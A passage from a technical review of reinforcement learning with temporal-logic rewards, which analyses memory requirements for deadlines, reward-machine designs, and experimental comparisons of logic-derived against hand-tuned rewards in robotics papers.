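| 0 m | 1 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

A larger h gives the robot more guidance from a distance, but also more credit for positions outside A, and this credit can accumulate. Suppose the software treats the soft label as the probability that the automaton moves from q₀ to q₁. With h = 0.1 m, if the robot waits 0.5 m from the centre, the automaton has a 4.7% chance of moving to q₁ at each step. After 60 steps, or three seconds at 20 Hz, the automaton is 95% likely to be in q₁, even though the robot never entered A. The best policy under such soft labels can therefore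 violate the formula.

Reducing h to 0.02 m makes these false visits negligible, but at a distance of 1 m the slope is then practically zero, so the robot again gets no guidance towards A.

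## What memory does a learner need when the formula contains deadlines?

The automata so far record which events have happened, but not when. This is enough for F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c but not for the rule that Bozkurt and colleagues use in their experiments, "after each visit to a target, return to the centre within 30 steps":

G( target → F[0,30] centre )

Suppose two robots are at the same position outside the centre, and each must return within 30 steps of visiting the target. One visited the target 5 steps ago and the other 28 steps ago. An automaton with the modes "no return due", "return due" and "failed" is in "return due" for both. But the first robot has 25 steps left and can take a slow, safe route, while the second has only two. The best action depends on the time since the visit, so the learner needs a clock as well as a mode.

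One clock is enough for this rule, even if the robot visits targets repeatedly. A return to the centre satisfies the rule for all earlier visits, so the clock only has to track the oldest visit since the last return. If all steps have the same length, a counter with 30 values can replace the clock.

The STL version of the running example, with its two 30-second deadlines, needs two clocks. One measures the time since the start. The other measures the time since the latest visit to A in the first 30 seconds, because that visit leaves the most time for B. At 20 Hz, the two clocks have about 360,000 possible combinations, which is a lot to store in a table, but a neural network needs only two extra inputs.

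Other rules need more clocks. If the robot must return between 20 and 30 steps after each visit, one return satisfies the rule only for visits made 20 to 30 steps earlier. The learner still has to time the more recent visits separately.

### Storing the past

The most direct solution is the added history that Aksaray and colleagues use. The state of their τ-MDP consists of the robot's last τ states. They consider formulas of the form G[0,T] φ or F[0,T] φ, where φ covers a shorter stretch of time. The number of stored states is

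τ = ⌈hrz(φ)/Δt⌉ + 1

Here Δt is the time step, ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and hrz(φ), the horizon of φ, is how far ahead one must look to decide whether φ is true.

A one-dimensional example in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) shows why the learner stores past states. The system must visit both the zone from −2.5 to 0 and the zone from 0 to 2.5 within 3 steps of any moment. It is now at 1.5. If its last four positions were −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, it must enter the negative zone at the next step. If they were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it can stay for now.

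The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the deadline. For the return rule, τ is 31, so a grid of 36 cells has 36³¹ sequences of that length, or about 10⁴⁸. Even if the robot can only stay in place or move to one of the eight neighbouring cells, about 10²⁸ remain.

A neural network's input grows only in proportion to τ, because the network doesn't need a table entry for each history. The toaster robot's state had 21 numbers, so a stack of 31 states would have 651. A 30-second deadline at 20 Hz would require 601 states, or 12,621 numbers.

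In Aksaray and colleagues' method, the formula's outer operator doesn't add to the stack, so they can handle long missions with short inner deadlines. For STL in general, the stack has to cover the formula's entire horizon, according to *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*. The same paper adds δ more states to check whether a trajectory would still satisfy the formula if delayed by up to δ steps. A sequence without deadlines, such as F(a ∧ F b), has no finite horizon, so the stack would have to hold the whole episode.

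### One flag per subformula

Most of the stored history is unnecessary. To visit A at least once in every window of h steps, the robot only has to know how long ago it was last there. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, therefore replace the history with one number per subformula, called a flag:

- For "eventually", the flag jumps to 1 when the condition holds and otherwise falls by 1/h per step until it reaches 0.
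- For "always", the flag rises by 1/h per step while the condition holds, up to 1, and drops to 0 when it fails.

The printed update rule swaps the minimum and maximum, presumably by mistake, so flags would drop to 0 or jump to 1 after one step.

The robot's state together with its flags forms what they call an F-MDP. Each flag multiplies the number of states by h + 1, whereas each stored state in a τ-MDP can multiply it by the size of the grid. They compared the two methods on a 6 × 6 grid, where a robot had to visit A and B within h steps of every moment in a 12-step period. Both methods trained for 10,000 episodes:

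| h | Table entries with flags | Training time with flags | Success with flags | Table entries with history | Training time with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,916 | 6 min | 67.9% | 17,000 | 21 min |
| 4 | 8,100 | 18 min | 82.4% | 1 million | 290 min |
| 5 | 11,664 | 24 min | 84.3% | 8.1 million | too large to run |

The method saves memory by accepting a smaller set of formulas. Inside the outer operator, it allows "eventually" and "always" subformulas joined by "and" and "or", but no further nesting of temporal operators.

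Some formulas without deeper nesting also cause problems. The return rule is equivalent to "at every step, the robot is not at a target or will be at the centre within 30 steps". A flag for the second half records whether the robot was at the centre in the last 30 steps, while the first half refers to the present step. Together they would check whether the robot was at the centre before each visit, not whether it returned afterwards.

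Ikemoto and Ushio avoid this mismatch by assuming that the time windows of all subformulas end at the same step. They show that the robot's state and its flags are then enough to predict the next flags, so the combined state is Markovian. They also extend the method to continuous control by giving the flags to a neural network as numbers between −0.5 and 0.5.

### A reward that counts failures

The τ-MDP and the F-MDP use the same kind of reward, and it weakens their guarantee. For an "always" formula, the learner gets −e^(−β) at each step if the latest window satisfies φ and −1 otherwise. The experiments used β = 50, which makes the first value practically zero, so the return is minus the number of failed windows.

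Suppose an episode has 13 windows and each failed window gives a reward of −1. One policy fails exactly one window in every episode, so its expected return is −1. Another fails all 13 in 10% of episodes and none in the rest, so its expected return is −1.3. Maximizing expected return therefore favors the first policy, even though it never satisfies the formula and the second satisfies it in 90% of episodes.

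Both papers claim a bound that would rule this out. For 13 windows and β = 50, it puts the learned policy's satisfaction probability within about 5 percentage points of the best possible. But Aksaray and colleagues assume in their proof that taking the logarithm of each episode's total before averaging doesn't change which policy is best, and the example shows that it can.

Their experiments also include a version that uses the robustness score of each window instead of a true-or-false value. After 2,000 training episodes on a 4 × 4 grid with h = 2, this version satisfied the formula in 93.6% of tests, compared with 73.2% for the true-or-false version. They attribute the difference to partial credit for windows that almost satisfy φ.

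### Learning what to remember

A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns how to update them. The most common type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The designer doesn't have to choose a window or restrict the formula, and the memory has a fixed size. But the network has to learn from the reward alone to start counting at a target and that 30 steps matter, which isn't guaranteed to work. The designer also can't easily inspect what the network has stored.

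### Adding clocks to the automaton

A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks that advance as time passes. Its transitions can depend on the clocks' values and can reset them to 0. For the return rule, visiting a target would reset the clock unless a return was already due. The automaton would enter the failure state if the clock passed 30 before the robot reached the centre.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, combine a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton with a clock. They write tasks in metric interval temporal logic, which has time intervals, as STL does, but uses true-or-false propositions. They tested the method only on grids. In the largest test, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid had to visit *a* between steps 10 and 15 and *b* between steps 25 and 30. The robot moved as intended 80% of the time and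 read its position correctly 90% of the time. The policy succeeded in about 90% of trials.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their automaton measures every interval against a single global clock. It therefore can't time the return rule's deadline, which starts when the robot reaches a target.

The trained task also differs from the paper's formula. In the smaller test, the formula includes G F[5,10] a, which requires a visit to *a* between 5 and 10 steps after every moment, so visits can be at most 6 steps apart. The robot instead learned to visit *a* between steps 5 and 10 and *b* between steps 15 and 20. An early visit counted as a violation, although the formula allows it. The 90% success rate therefore shows that the robot can learn to meet fixed time windows, but it doesn't show that the robot satisfies the formula.

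### The STL reward machine

Bozkurt and colleagues aim to cover all of STL with what they call one-clock alternating timed automata. Such an automaton can create copies of itself during a run, each with a single clock. When a transition contains an "or", the learner chooses between the options with an extra action, like the ε-actions of an LDBA. An "and" creates several copies, all of which must accept.

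Their example requires the robot to reach the region between 3 and 5 eventually and, from then on, to return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The automaton has five locations, which are its modes:

- *Waiting*, before the learner commits to having reached the region.
- *Watching*, which is accepting and stays active to catch future departures.
- *Timing*, which is not accepting and starts with a clock at 0 when the robot leaves.
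- *Returned*, which is accepting and permanent.
- *Failed*, which is not accepting and permanent.

When the robot leaves the region, one copy keeps monitoring and a new copy starts timing. If the robot is still outside at the next observation, the monitoring copy creates another timing copy.

The reward machine stores these copies in a list. Each entry has one clock value and a probability for each location, and the probabilities across the whole list sum to 1. At an "and", the probability splits equally between the branches. If a branch resets the clock, its share goes into a new entry. The reward is r times the total probability in accepting locations.

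The probabilities also express how close the robot is to violating a predicate. In the example, a robot on the border of the region counts as inside with probability 0.5. This rises to 1 at a distance of 0.5 inside the border and falls to 0 at the same distance outside. With r = 0.1, four observations give the following results:

| Step | Position | Time since last observation | Watching | First timer | Second timer | Reward |
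|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | – | – | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 timing | – | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 timing, 0.1 returned | 0.2 timing | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 returned, 0.1 failed | 0.2 returned | 0.09 |

At step 1, the learner commits, which moves all the probability to "watching" wherever the robot is. At step 2, the robot is 0.1 inside the border, so it counts as inside with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 splits between watching and a new timer. At step 3, the robot is exactly on the border, so half of the watching probability stays and the other half splits between watching and a second timer. The first timer's clock is at 0.9, so half of its probability moves to "returned" and half stays on the timer. At step 4, the robot is well inside the region, but the first timer's clock has reached 1.2, which is too late, so its remaining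 0.1 moves to "failed". The second timer's clock is only at 0.3, so its 0.2 moves to "returned".

The robot permanently loses a tenth of its reward even though it was never outside the region after committing. This loss is intentional because it gives the learner a reason to stay away from the border.

### What a return below 1 means

With a discount factor of 1 − r, a reward of r at every step gives a return of 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The expected return is 1 only if the automaton is in an accepting location at every step with probability 1. The location "timing" isn't accepting, so a robot that leaves the region and returns in time satisfies the formula but gets a return below 1.

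In the main experiment, the robot has to visit two targets and return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Every visit starts a timer, so no policy that satisfies this formula can have a return of 1. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to any successful policy there.

Bozkurt and colleagues also say that the expected return is a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, but this can't hold in general because the reward averages over the parts of an "and". The formula in the experiment has three parts: visit the targets in order, return after each visit, and stay out of the unsafe regions. Suppose each part gets a third of the probability. A robot that stays in the centre forever is always safe and, because it never visits a target, vacuously satisfies the rule about returning. Its expected return is about 0.67, but its probability of satisfying the whole formula is 0.

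Staying in the centre can even earn a higher return than trying to satisfy all three parts. If a policy satisfies all three 60% of the time and otherwise enters an unsafe region almost immediately, its return is at most about 0.6, which is less than the learner would get by staying in the centre.

The equal split also makes later deadlines less important than earlier ones. With true-or-false predicates, each step at a target halves the probability still assigned to watching for visits. After five steps at the first target, only 1/32 of the return rule's share is left. If the robot then goes to the second target and never returns, it violates the formula but loses at most about 3% of that share, or 1% of the total. Returning would still earn slightly more reward, but a small gain elsewhere could outweigh the difference.

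### What the experiments found

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments from Gymnasium, a standard software library: a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each one, the task concerned a single scaled horizontal position x. The robot had to reach x > 3 and then x < −3, while always staying between −6 and 6. The full task added the return rule, with a centre between −2 and 2. (The printed inequalities for the centre require x to be at least 2 and at most −2 at the same time, presumably a misprint.)

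The list could hold 50 entries. If it was full, any new entry counted as failed. The experiments also included a version with true-or-false predicates. The baselines were an LSTM and networks that received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, so 500 values could cover a whole episode. All methods used proximal policy optimisation for 400,000 steps with five random seeds.

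On the task without the return rule, both versions of the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the baselines were competitive on only one arm, Fetch. With the return rule, the baselines did much worse, while both versions still reached satisfaction rates at or near 1. The two versions generally had similar satisfaction rates, but the one with probabilities usually had higher robustness scores.

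These are strong results for the reward machine as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of its memory. The baselines also had a different reward, the robustness score of the trajectory so far, given at every step. As shown earlier, adding up robustness scores can favour a trajectory that violates the formula. The network with 500 past values had all the information it needed about x, so missing information can't explain its poor results. It may have done poorly because of the reward, or because 400,000 steps were too few to learn from so many inputs. Bozkurt and colleagues could have separated these effects by training the LSTM on the reward machine's rewards.

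The paper presents its results only as learning curves, which were smoothed by first replacing each value with the highest one nearby. This raises all the curves, especially those that fluctuate.

The experiments also depart from the theory by using a discount factor of 0.99 everywhere, instead of the reward machine's state-dependent factors described earlier (1 − r in accepting locations and 1 − r² elsewhere). Delays therefore reduce the return more. If the robot needs 100 steps to visit both targets, the part of the return for visiting them falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37% of its full value. With the return split into equal thirds, a policy that visits them then has a return of at most 0.79, compared with 0.67 for staying in the centre. If the trip carries more than about a 15% risk of entering an unsafe region at the start, staying in the centre has the higher return. The high satisfaction rates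 suggest that the trained robots didn't face such a risk.

The test task didn't require the list, because its steps all have the same length and only the oldest unsettled visit matters for the return rule. A deterministic automaton could track the full task with at most 94 states: three stages of the target sequence, each with 31 values for the return deadline, plus one failure state. Bozkurt and colleagues didn't use this simpler method as a baseline. The list would be more useful for formulas with several overlapping deadlines or observations at irregular times, but the experiments didn't test either.

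## Do logic-derived rewards beat hand-tuned ones in experiments?

Most of the experiments so far compared one logical reward with another. To learn whether writing a formula is worthwhile, researchers have to compare it with a hand-designed reward for the same task. Few such direct comparisons appear to exist. The earliest is the arm and toaster study by Li and colleagues, who believed they were the first to use temporal logic for reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions.

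### The arm and the toaster

The first simulated task, described at the start, had one goal and two obstacles. The hand-designed rewards were the weighted sum of distances (the continuous reward) and the fixed bonuses and penalties (the discrete reward).

In the second task, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order, with a third obstacle in the way. The discrete reward gave +5 for visiting goals in the right order, −5 for visiting them in the wrong order and −2 for being inside an obstacle. The continuous reward was

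r = −c₁ · d_next + c₂ · (sum of distances to the other two goals) + c₃ · (sum of distances to the obstacles)

where d_next is the distance to the next goal. Li and colleagues ran a grid search over the coefficients and reported the best outcome. They trained with each reward on four random seeds, for 200 updates on the first task and 500 on the second. Each update used 30 trajectories (20 according to a figure caption). The hand-designed rewards also got a second chance with a version of the algorithm that learns from the reward after each step, which a robustness score for the whole trajectory doesn't allow. It helped only slightly.

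On the first task, the well-tuned continuous reward did about as well as the logical one. On the second, the logical reward did considerably better, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy because the arm so rarely received any reward.

Li and colleagues then trained a real Baxter robot to put bread into a toaster. For each reward, the robot made 800 attempts of about six seconds, with the toaster removed to avoid collisions. The policy trained with the logical reward succeeded in all 10 test trials. The policy trained with the comparison reward didn't learn when to open the gripper, so it failed at the task.

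That comparison reward was

r = −c₁ · d_slot + c₂ · d_toaster − c₃ · |gripper opening − target|

The target was 0 (closed) until the gripper had come within 3 cm of the slot's centre, and 100 (open) from then on. A robot that has learned to keep the gripper closed but not yet to open it gets 0 from the last term until it comes within that distance. It then gets −100c₃ at every remaining step, so it loses reward by reaching the slot. A smaller c₃ reduces this loss but also weakens the incentive to open the gripper.

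The same mistake lowers the robustness score very little. Under the formula, if the gripper is in the slot, it must be open from the next step on. The score of an implication is never lower than minus the score of its condition, so the loss is at most the depth of the gripper inside the slot region. This may explain part of the difference between the two policies.

The obstacle term is also crude because it rewards distance from the toaster everywhere, even though the slot is part of the toaster. Li and colleagues themselves point out that a collision penalty is needed only on contact. The logical reward beat this hand-designed reward in the experiment, but an experienced engineer could probably have written a better one by hand.

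### Scoring both sides by robustness

Li and colleagues compared the learning curves by computing the robustness score of every trajectory, whichever reward had trained the policy. This made sense because returns on different scales can't be compared directly, and a positive robustness score guarantees that a trajectory satisfies the formula. But the policies trained with the logic-derived reward had been trained to maximise this same score.

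A gap between two robustness curves may reflect a difference in safety margin rather than in success. Zhao and Campos (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, note that robustness can keep growing after the success rate has reached 100%. Suppose one policy holds the arm's tip 0.02 from the goal and another holds it 0.15 away, both well clear of the obstacles. Both policies satisfy the formula, but their robustness scores are 0.18 and 0.05.

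The formula for the second task adds another problem. It expresses "don't revisit a goal" as

G(goal → X G ¬goal)

which forbids the arm from being in the goal region at any step after its first step there. If the tip stays inside for two steps in a row, it violates the formula even though it never left and came back. The hand-designed rewards didn't include this rule, so a policy trained with them could visit all three goals in order, avoid every obstacle and still get a negative score. It would have been fairer to count the trajectories that visited the goals in order without a collision. The trials on the real robot are more convincing for this reason, because placing the toast is a result that doesn't depend on either reward.

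### Tuning, history and seeds

A fair test also needs equal tuning effort. In simulation, the grid search gave the continuous reward an advantage because the comparison used its best setting. On the robot, Li and colleagues considered an exhaustive search infeasible and tuned the coefficients by hand. The logical reward also needed some manual tuning there, to scale the gripper's part of the score correctly. A better procedure would allow each reward the same number of training runs for tuning, fix the settings, and then compare new runs.

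The logic-derived and hand-designed rewards should also have the same information about the past. Otherwise, a hand-designed reward may lose simply because it can't track which goal comes next. Li and colleagues handled this well by giving their hand-designed rewards for the second task a record of the goals already visited, and by making the toaster reward depend on whether the gripper had ever been near the slot. Their policies also had separate parameters for each step of the episode, so they could carry out a sequence without any other memory.

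The number of training runs matters because the same reward can produce a good policy with one seed and a bad one with another. If two rewards are equally good, the chance that all four runs with the first beat all four with the second is 1 in 70. Four seeds per reward can be enough to detect a large, consistent gap, but not to settle a close result like the one on the first arm task.

The toaster policy succeeded in all 10 trials. If the trials are independent, the designer can be 95% confident that this policy succeeds at least 74% of the time. To find out how often retraining with another 800 attempts would produce a policy as good, the designer would need to repeat the training several times.

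### Mixed results on standard tasks

In *Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson (2022) turned the method into a tool called STLGym, which converts STL formulas into rewards for standard simulated environments. They report that it trains agents to satisfy specifications better than traditional approaches, and that it can refine behaviour an agent has already learned. Some of their specifications came from Balakrishnan and Deshmukh.

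Satisfaction is a better measure than average robustness, but it can still favour the policy trained on the formula. In Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's cart-pole test, for example, the formula set a stricter limit on the pole's angle than the conventional reward did, so the conventional reward did not encourage a policy to meet that limit. They avoided this problem by measuring how long the pole stayed up, which the conventional reward does encourage, and their logical reward still did better early on.

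In Adalat and Belardinelli's experiments with reward monitors, the conventional reward did better than the graded logical one on five of six control tasks.

### A four-legged robot in 2026

*Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) compared an STL reward with the standard hand-designed reward for Barkour, Google's four-legged robot, entirely in simulation. The robot had to move at a commanded speed, and the STL formulas also prescribed a gait for each speed range: a walking trot up to 0.7 m/s, a trot up to 1.7 m/s and a bound above that. Other formulas limited joint torque, body tilt and body height.

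The learning algorithm, network, training budget of 400 million steps and range of commands were the same for both rewards. Atasever and colleagues then tested each policy 20 times at each of nine speeds. A test counted as a success if the robot's average forward speed was within 15% of the command, which is a measure that neither reward used directly. They also measured the energy used, divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled. The table shows six of the nine speeds:

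| Commanded speed | Success, STL reward | Success, hand-designed reward | Energy, STL reward | Energy, hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 100% | 100% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 m/s | 100% | 100% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 m/s | 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 m/s | 100% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2.0 m/s | 100% | 0% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2.1 m/s | 70% | 0% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The two rewards tied on speed across the full training range, which went up to 1.9 m/s. Energy use was lower with the hand-designed reward at low speeds and with the STL reward at high speeds.

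The drop from 100% to 0% at 2.0 m/s may reflect only a small difference in speed. To pass, the robot had to average at least 1.615 m/s when the command was 1.9 m/s and at least 1.70 m/s when it was 2.0 m/s. A robot with a top speed of 1.65 m/s would pass every test at 1.9 m/s and fail every test at 2.0 m/s.

The clearest advantage of the STL reward was in gait. The policy trained with it used the intended gait at every speed, while the policy trained with the hand-designed reward didn't switch to a bound at 1.9 m/s. But only the STL reward described the intended gaits, since the hand-designed one was a general locomotion reward. Atasever and colleagues also judged the gaits by watching videos, which leaves room for bias.

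The designers also had to design a conventional reward to build the STL one. They took the STL reward's thresholds from 150 expert trajectories, which came from three policies they had first trained with a revised version of the conventional reward.

They also tested whether the temporal part of the formulas matters. The STL reward normally covered a window of 30 time steps, or 0.6 seconds. With a window of 1 step, which removes nearly all of the history, the success rate averaged 100% across all speeds, compared with 95.6% for the full window. The policy consistently used the intended gaits only with windows of at least 10 steps. So the temporal part helped with the gait, but the advantage in speed must have come from something else in the reward.

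### When language models write the formulas

Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, generated the structure of the formulas. The researchers again took the thresholds from expert trajectories and discarded any formula whose median score on those trajectories was negative.

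The comparison with the hand-designed reward is more even in one set of tests, where the formulas didn't prescribe a gait. The reward from GPT-5.5's formulas succeeded in every test at all nine speeds. With Qwen's formulas, every test from 1.6 m/s upwards ended early because the robot fell or broke another of the simulator's limits. The hand-designed reward succeeded in every test at 1.9 m/s but in only 5% at 2.0 m/s, so it did better than the reward from Qwen's formulas but worse than the one from GPT-5.5's. Its drop at 2.0 m/s fits the suggestion that its policy's top speed was close to the cutoff of 1.70 m/s.

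GPT-5.5 also wrote an ordinary numerical reward in code, without temporal logic. The policy trained with this reward succeeded in every test too, and it used less energy than the policy trained with GPT-5.5's formulas at every speed up to 1.6 m/s. A reward can therefore beat the standard one at high speeds without using a logic formula.

Both of these policies used a bound-like gait at every speed. At 0.3 m/s, the robot bounced with rapid steps, a gait the researchers call "visibly unnatural and undesirable", but it passed every test because its average speed was right. A success measure that is independent of both rewards can still omit something the designer cares about.

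When the formulas did prescribe gaits, Qwen's now led to success at every speed, although the gait was wrong at the five lowest. GPT-5.5's formulas and its numerical reward both failed every test from 1.9 m/s upwards. The human-written formulas succeeded in every test, including those at 2.1 m/s, where the earlier paper reported 70% success. Neither paper explains this difference or reports how many times the researchers trained each policy, so a gap of 30 percentage points between two rewards could also come from differences between training runs.

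### A hand-tuned reward checked against a formula

The F-16 study by Beirami and Islam used logic to correct a policy after training, not to train it. The policy controlled the throttle of a simulated F-16 to hold a commanded airspeed. Its reward was a weighted sum of the relative speed error, a penalty for abrupt throttle changes and a bonus for staying within 5% of the commanded airspeed. Beirami and Islam tuned the weights with a coarse grid search.

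The STL formula required the error to stay within 5% during the last 10 seconds of a 60-second flight. Beirami and Islam used it only after training, in a filter that could override the policy's throttle command. The filter used the conformal margins described earlier to choose commands that should keep the formula satisfied. Another version, which they also call an STL shield, only limited how fast the throttle could change and didn't evaluate the formula.

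They tested each version in 20 flights per condition, with larger disturbances and stricter formulas in the harder conditions:

| Condition | Allowed error | Policy alone | With rate limit | With conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 4% for the last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3% for the last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Severe | 2% for the last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

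All three versions used the same policy, so the study doesn't compare a logical reward with a hand-designed one. It does show that a hand-tuned reward can produce a policy that satisfies a formula in every test. That result is less surprising given that the bonus already contained the formula's 5% condition and the task was simple, with a simulation that tracked only airspeed and engine power.

In the severe condition, the gap between 60% and 95% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the rate limit and the conformal filter could be. The filter also slowed the aircraft's response. When the commanded speed dropped from 500 to 450 feet per second, the aircraft settled in 2.3 seconds with the policy alone and 6.3 seconds with the filter added.

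Beirami and Islam trained the policy once, under normal conditions, and kept the 5% bonus when they tightened the formula to 2%. A designer who retrained the policy with a 2% bonus and some of the disturbances might have closed part of the gap without using logic.

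## Does a logical specification remove the weights?

A formula defines success without any coefficients. Suppose a robot has to bring its gripper to a slot and open it. One attempt has a margin of −0.1 for the distance and 0.3 for the opening. With equal weights, the sum is 0.2, so the attempt looks like a success. If the distance counts four times as much, the sum is −0.1. The robustness score is the smaller of the two margins, so it stays negative even if the designer multiplies either margin by any positive number.

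For any formula, the designer can multiply each predicate's margin by a different positive number without changing which trajectories score above zero, because the sign of the score depends only on the signs of the margins. If some trajectory scores above zero, the highest-scoring one satisfies the formula under any choice of multipliers, so a learner that searched perfectly in a world without noise would need no weights.

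Li and colleagues also argue that a logical specification helps learning, because only the few margins that are holding the robot back affect the score at any moment. In a weighted sum, the emphasis on each part stays constant.

### Scales decide which failure is worse

The multipliers do change how the score ranks one failure against another, and one success against another. The table shows four attempts at the gripper task, with the gripper's opening on its original scale from 0 to 100:

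| Attempt | Distance margin | Gripper margin | Score | Score with gripper margin divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | −0.3 m | −20 | −20 | −0.3 |
| Failure 2 | −0.9 m | −10 | −10 | −0.9 |
| Success 1 | 0.04 m | 30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Success 2 | 0.10 m | 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

On the original scale, the gripper alone determines the score in both failures, so the robot gets no credit for moving closer to the slot. After the division, distance alone determines the score, so the robot gets no credit for opening the gripper. The division also reverses the ranking of the two failures and of the two successes.

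With noise, the scale can also determine whether a policy that never succeeds has higher expected robustness than one that usually does, the problem described earlier. Suppose one policy succeeds with a score of 0.05 in 90% of attempts and closes the gripper 20 units too far in the rest. Another always stops 1 cm short and scores −0.01. On the original scale, their expected scores are −1.96 and −0.01, so the learner chooses the policy that never succeeds. After the division, the expected scores are 0.025 and −0.01, so it chooses the policy that usually succeeds.

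Li and colleagues, who normalised the gripper's part by hand, leave automatic normalisation to future work. A fixed recipe wouldn't settle the matter, because there are several reasonable ones. Suppose "open" means above 80, and the gripper can be up to 2 m from a slot region with a radius of 0.2 m. The gripper margin then runs from −80 to 20 and the distance margin from −1.8 m to 0.2 m:

- If the designer matches the best possible margins, one gripper unit is worth 1 cm.
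- If the designer matches the full ranges, it is worth 2 cm.
- If the designer matches the worst possible margins, it is worth 2.25 cm.

For the attempt that is 0.3 m and 20 units short, distance limits the score under the first recipe, and the gripper limits it under the other two. The conversion rate between centimetres and gripper units therefore acts like a coefficient. Choosing it badly does less harm than choosing a coefficient badly, because a failed attempt still can't get a positive score.

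True-or-false labels avoid the scaling problem, since multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number doesn't change whether it holds. But the resulting rewards are sparse, and the potentials used to make them dense contain numbers that also have to be chosen. The discount factor also implicitly favors speed over reliability.

Scale matters again in the STL reward machine by Bozkurt and colleagues. In their example, a predicate's probability rises from 0 to 1 as its margin goes from −0.5 to 0.5. For a distance in metres, that band is 1 m wide. On the gripper's scale, it covers a hundredth of the range, so the predicate is practically true or false. They split the reward equally between the branches of an "and", which is also a choice of weights.

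### Four weights in TGPO

Weights also return when researchers give the learner a reward at every step, as Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, did for STL tasks with several deadlines. The name stands for Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization. Their method works as follows:

1. It splits the formula into subgoals, which the robot must reach at a certain time or occupy for a certain interval, and constraints, which are regions it must avoid. The running example with deadlines becomes "be in A at time τ", "be in B at time τ + τ′" and "stay out of C for 60 seconds", where τ and τ′ can each be anything from 0 to 30 seconds.
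2. It proposes concrete times, such as A at second 12 and B at second 27. The proposals come partly from random sampling and partly from a search that favours schedules for which the critic network predicts a high return.
3. It trains a policy that receives the schedule as an input. The state also includes the time, the number of subgoals reached and a record of violated constraints, so the reward at each step doesn't depend on anything outside the state.
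4. After training, it samples schedules again and carries out the one that the critic rates highest.

The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Margin for the current subgoal | 0.5 |
| Progress | 1 when the robot completes a subgoal | 20 |
| Success | 1 if all subgoals are complete and no constraint was violated | 20 |
| Violation | 1 if the robot has violated a constraint | −3 for a point mass, a robot arm and a quadrotor; −3.5 for a wheeled robot; −1.5 for the four-legged Ant |

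The robot also gets the robustness score at the final step.

None of these weights follows from the formula, and together they determine how the reward trades one objective against another. If margins are in metres, completing a subgoal adds as much reward as being 1 m closer to the next one for 40 steps. As printed, the violation penalty applies at every step after the first violation. If the point mass can reach its last subgoal before the deadline only by crossing a forbidden region, the formula is violated whether or not it crosses. Counting only the progress bonus and the penalty, crossing gives more reward when at most 6 steps remain. With Ant's smaller penalty, the limit is 13 steps.

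Ant's smaller penalty may compensate for its longer episodes, which have 200 steps while the others have 100. A violation at the start therefore lowers the total reward by about 300 for Ant, the point mass, the arm and the quadrotor, and by about 350 for the wheeled robot. If that is the reason for the smaller penalty, the designer has to adjust the weight whenever the length of the task changes.

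The reward also doesn't always match the formula. A robot that reaches A at second 13 instead of second 12 can still satisfy the formula, but it misses its scheduled subgoal and gets no bonus for progress or success. For a subgoal that requires the robot to stay somewhere, the progress record checks only the first and last moments of the interval, so a robot that leaves and returns in between still gets the bonus.

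### What the ablation shows

Meng and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the success rate on ten formulas for the point mass, averaged over seven training runs:

| Reward terms | Added to the state | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness only | Time and flags | 11.73% |
| Robustness, violation | Time and flags | 46.85% |
| Robustness, violation, progress | Time and flags | 49.80% |
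| Robustness, violation, distance | Time and flags | 84.59% |
| Robustness, violation, distance | Time | 47.51% |
| Robustness, violation, distance | Nothing | 11.43% |
| All | All | 88.99% |

The violation penalty and the distance term account for most of the improvement. Adding the remaining terms raised the success rate from 84.59% to 88.99%, but the standard deviations were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance. Memory mattered as much as the reward, since a three-term reward without memory did no better than robustness alone with memory.

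These results show that the extra terms help, but not that their weights have to be close to 0.5, 20 and −3. The ablation removes whole terms and doesn't vary the weights of the rest. If the success rate stayed the same when each weight was halved or doubled, the designer would have little to tune.

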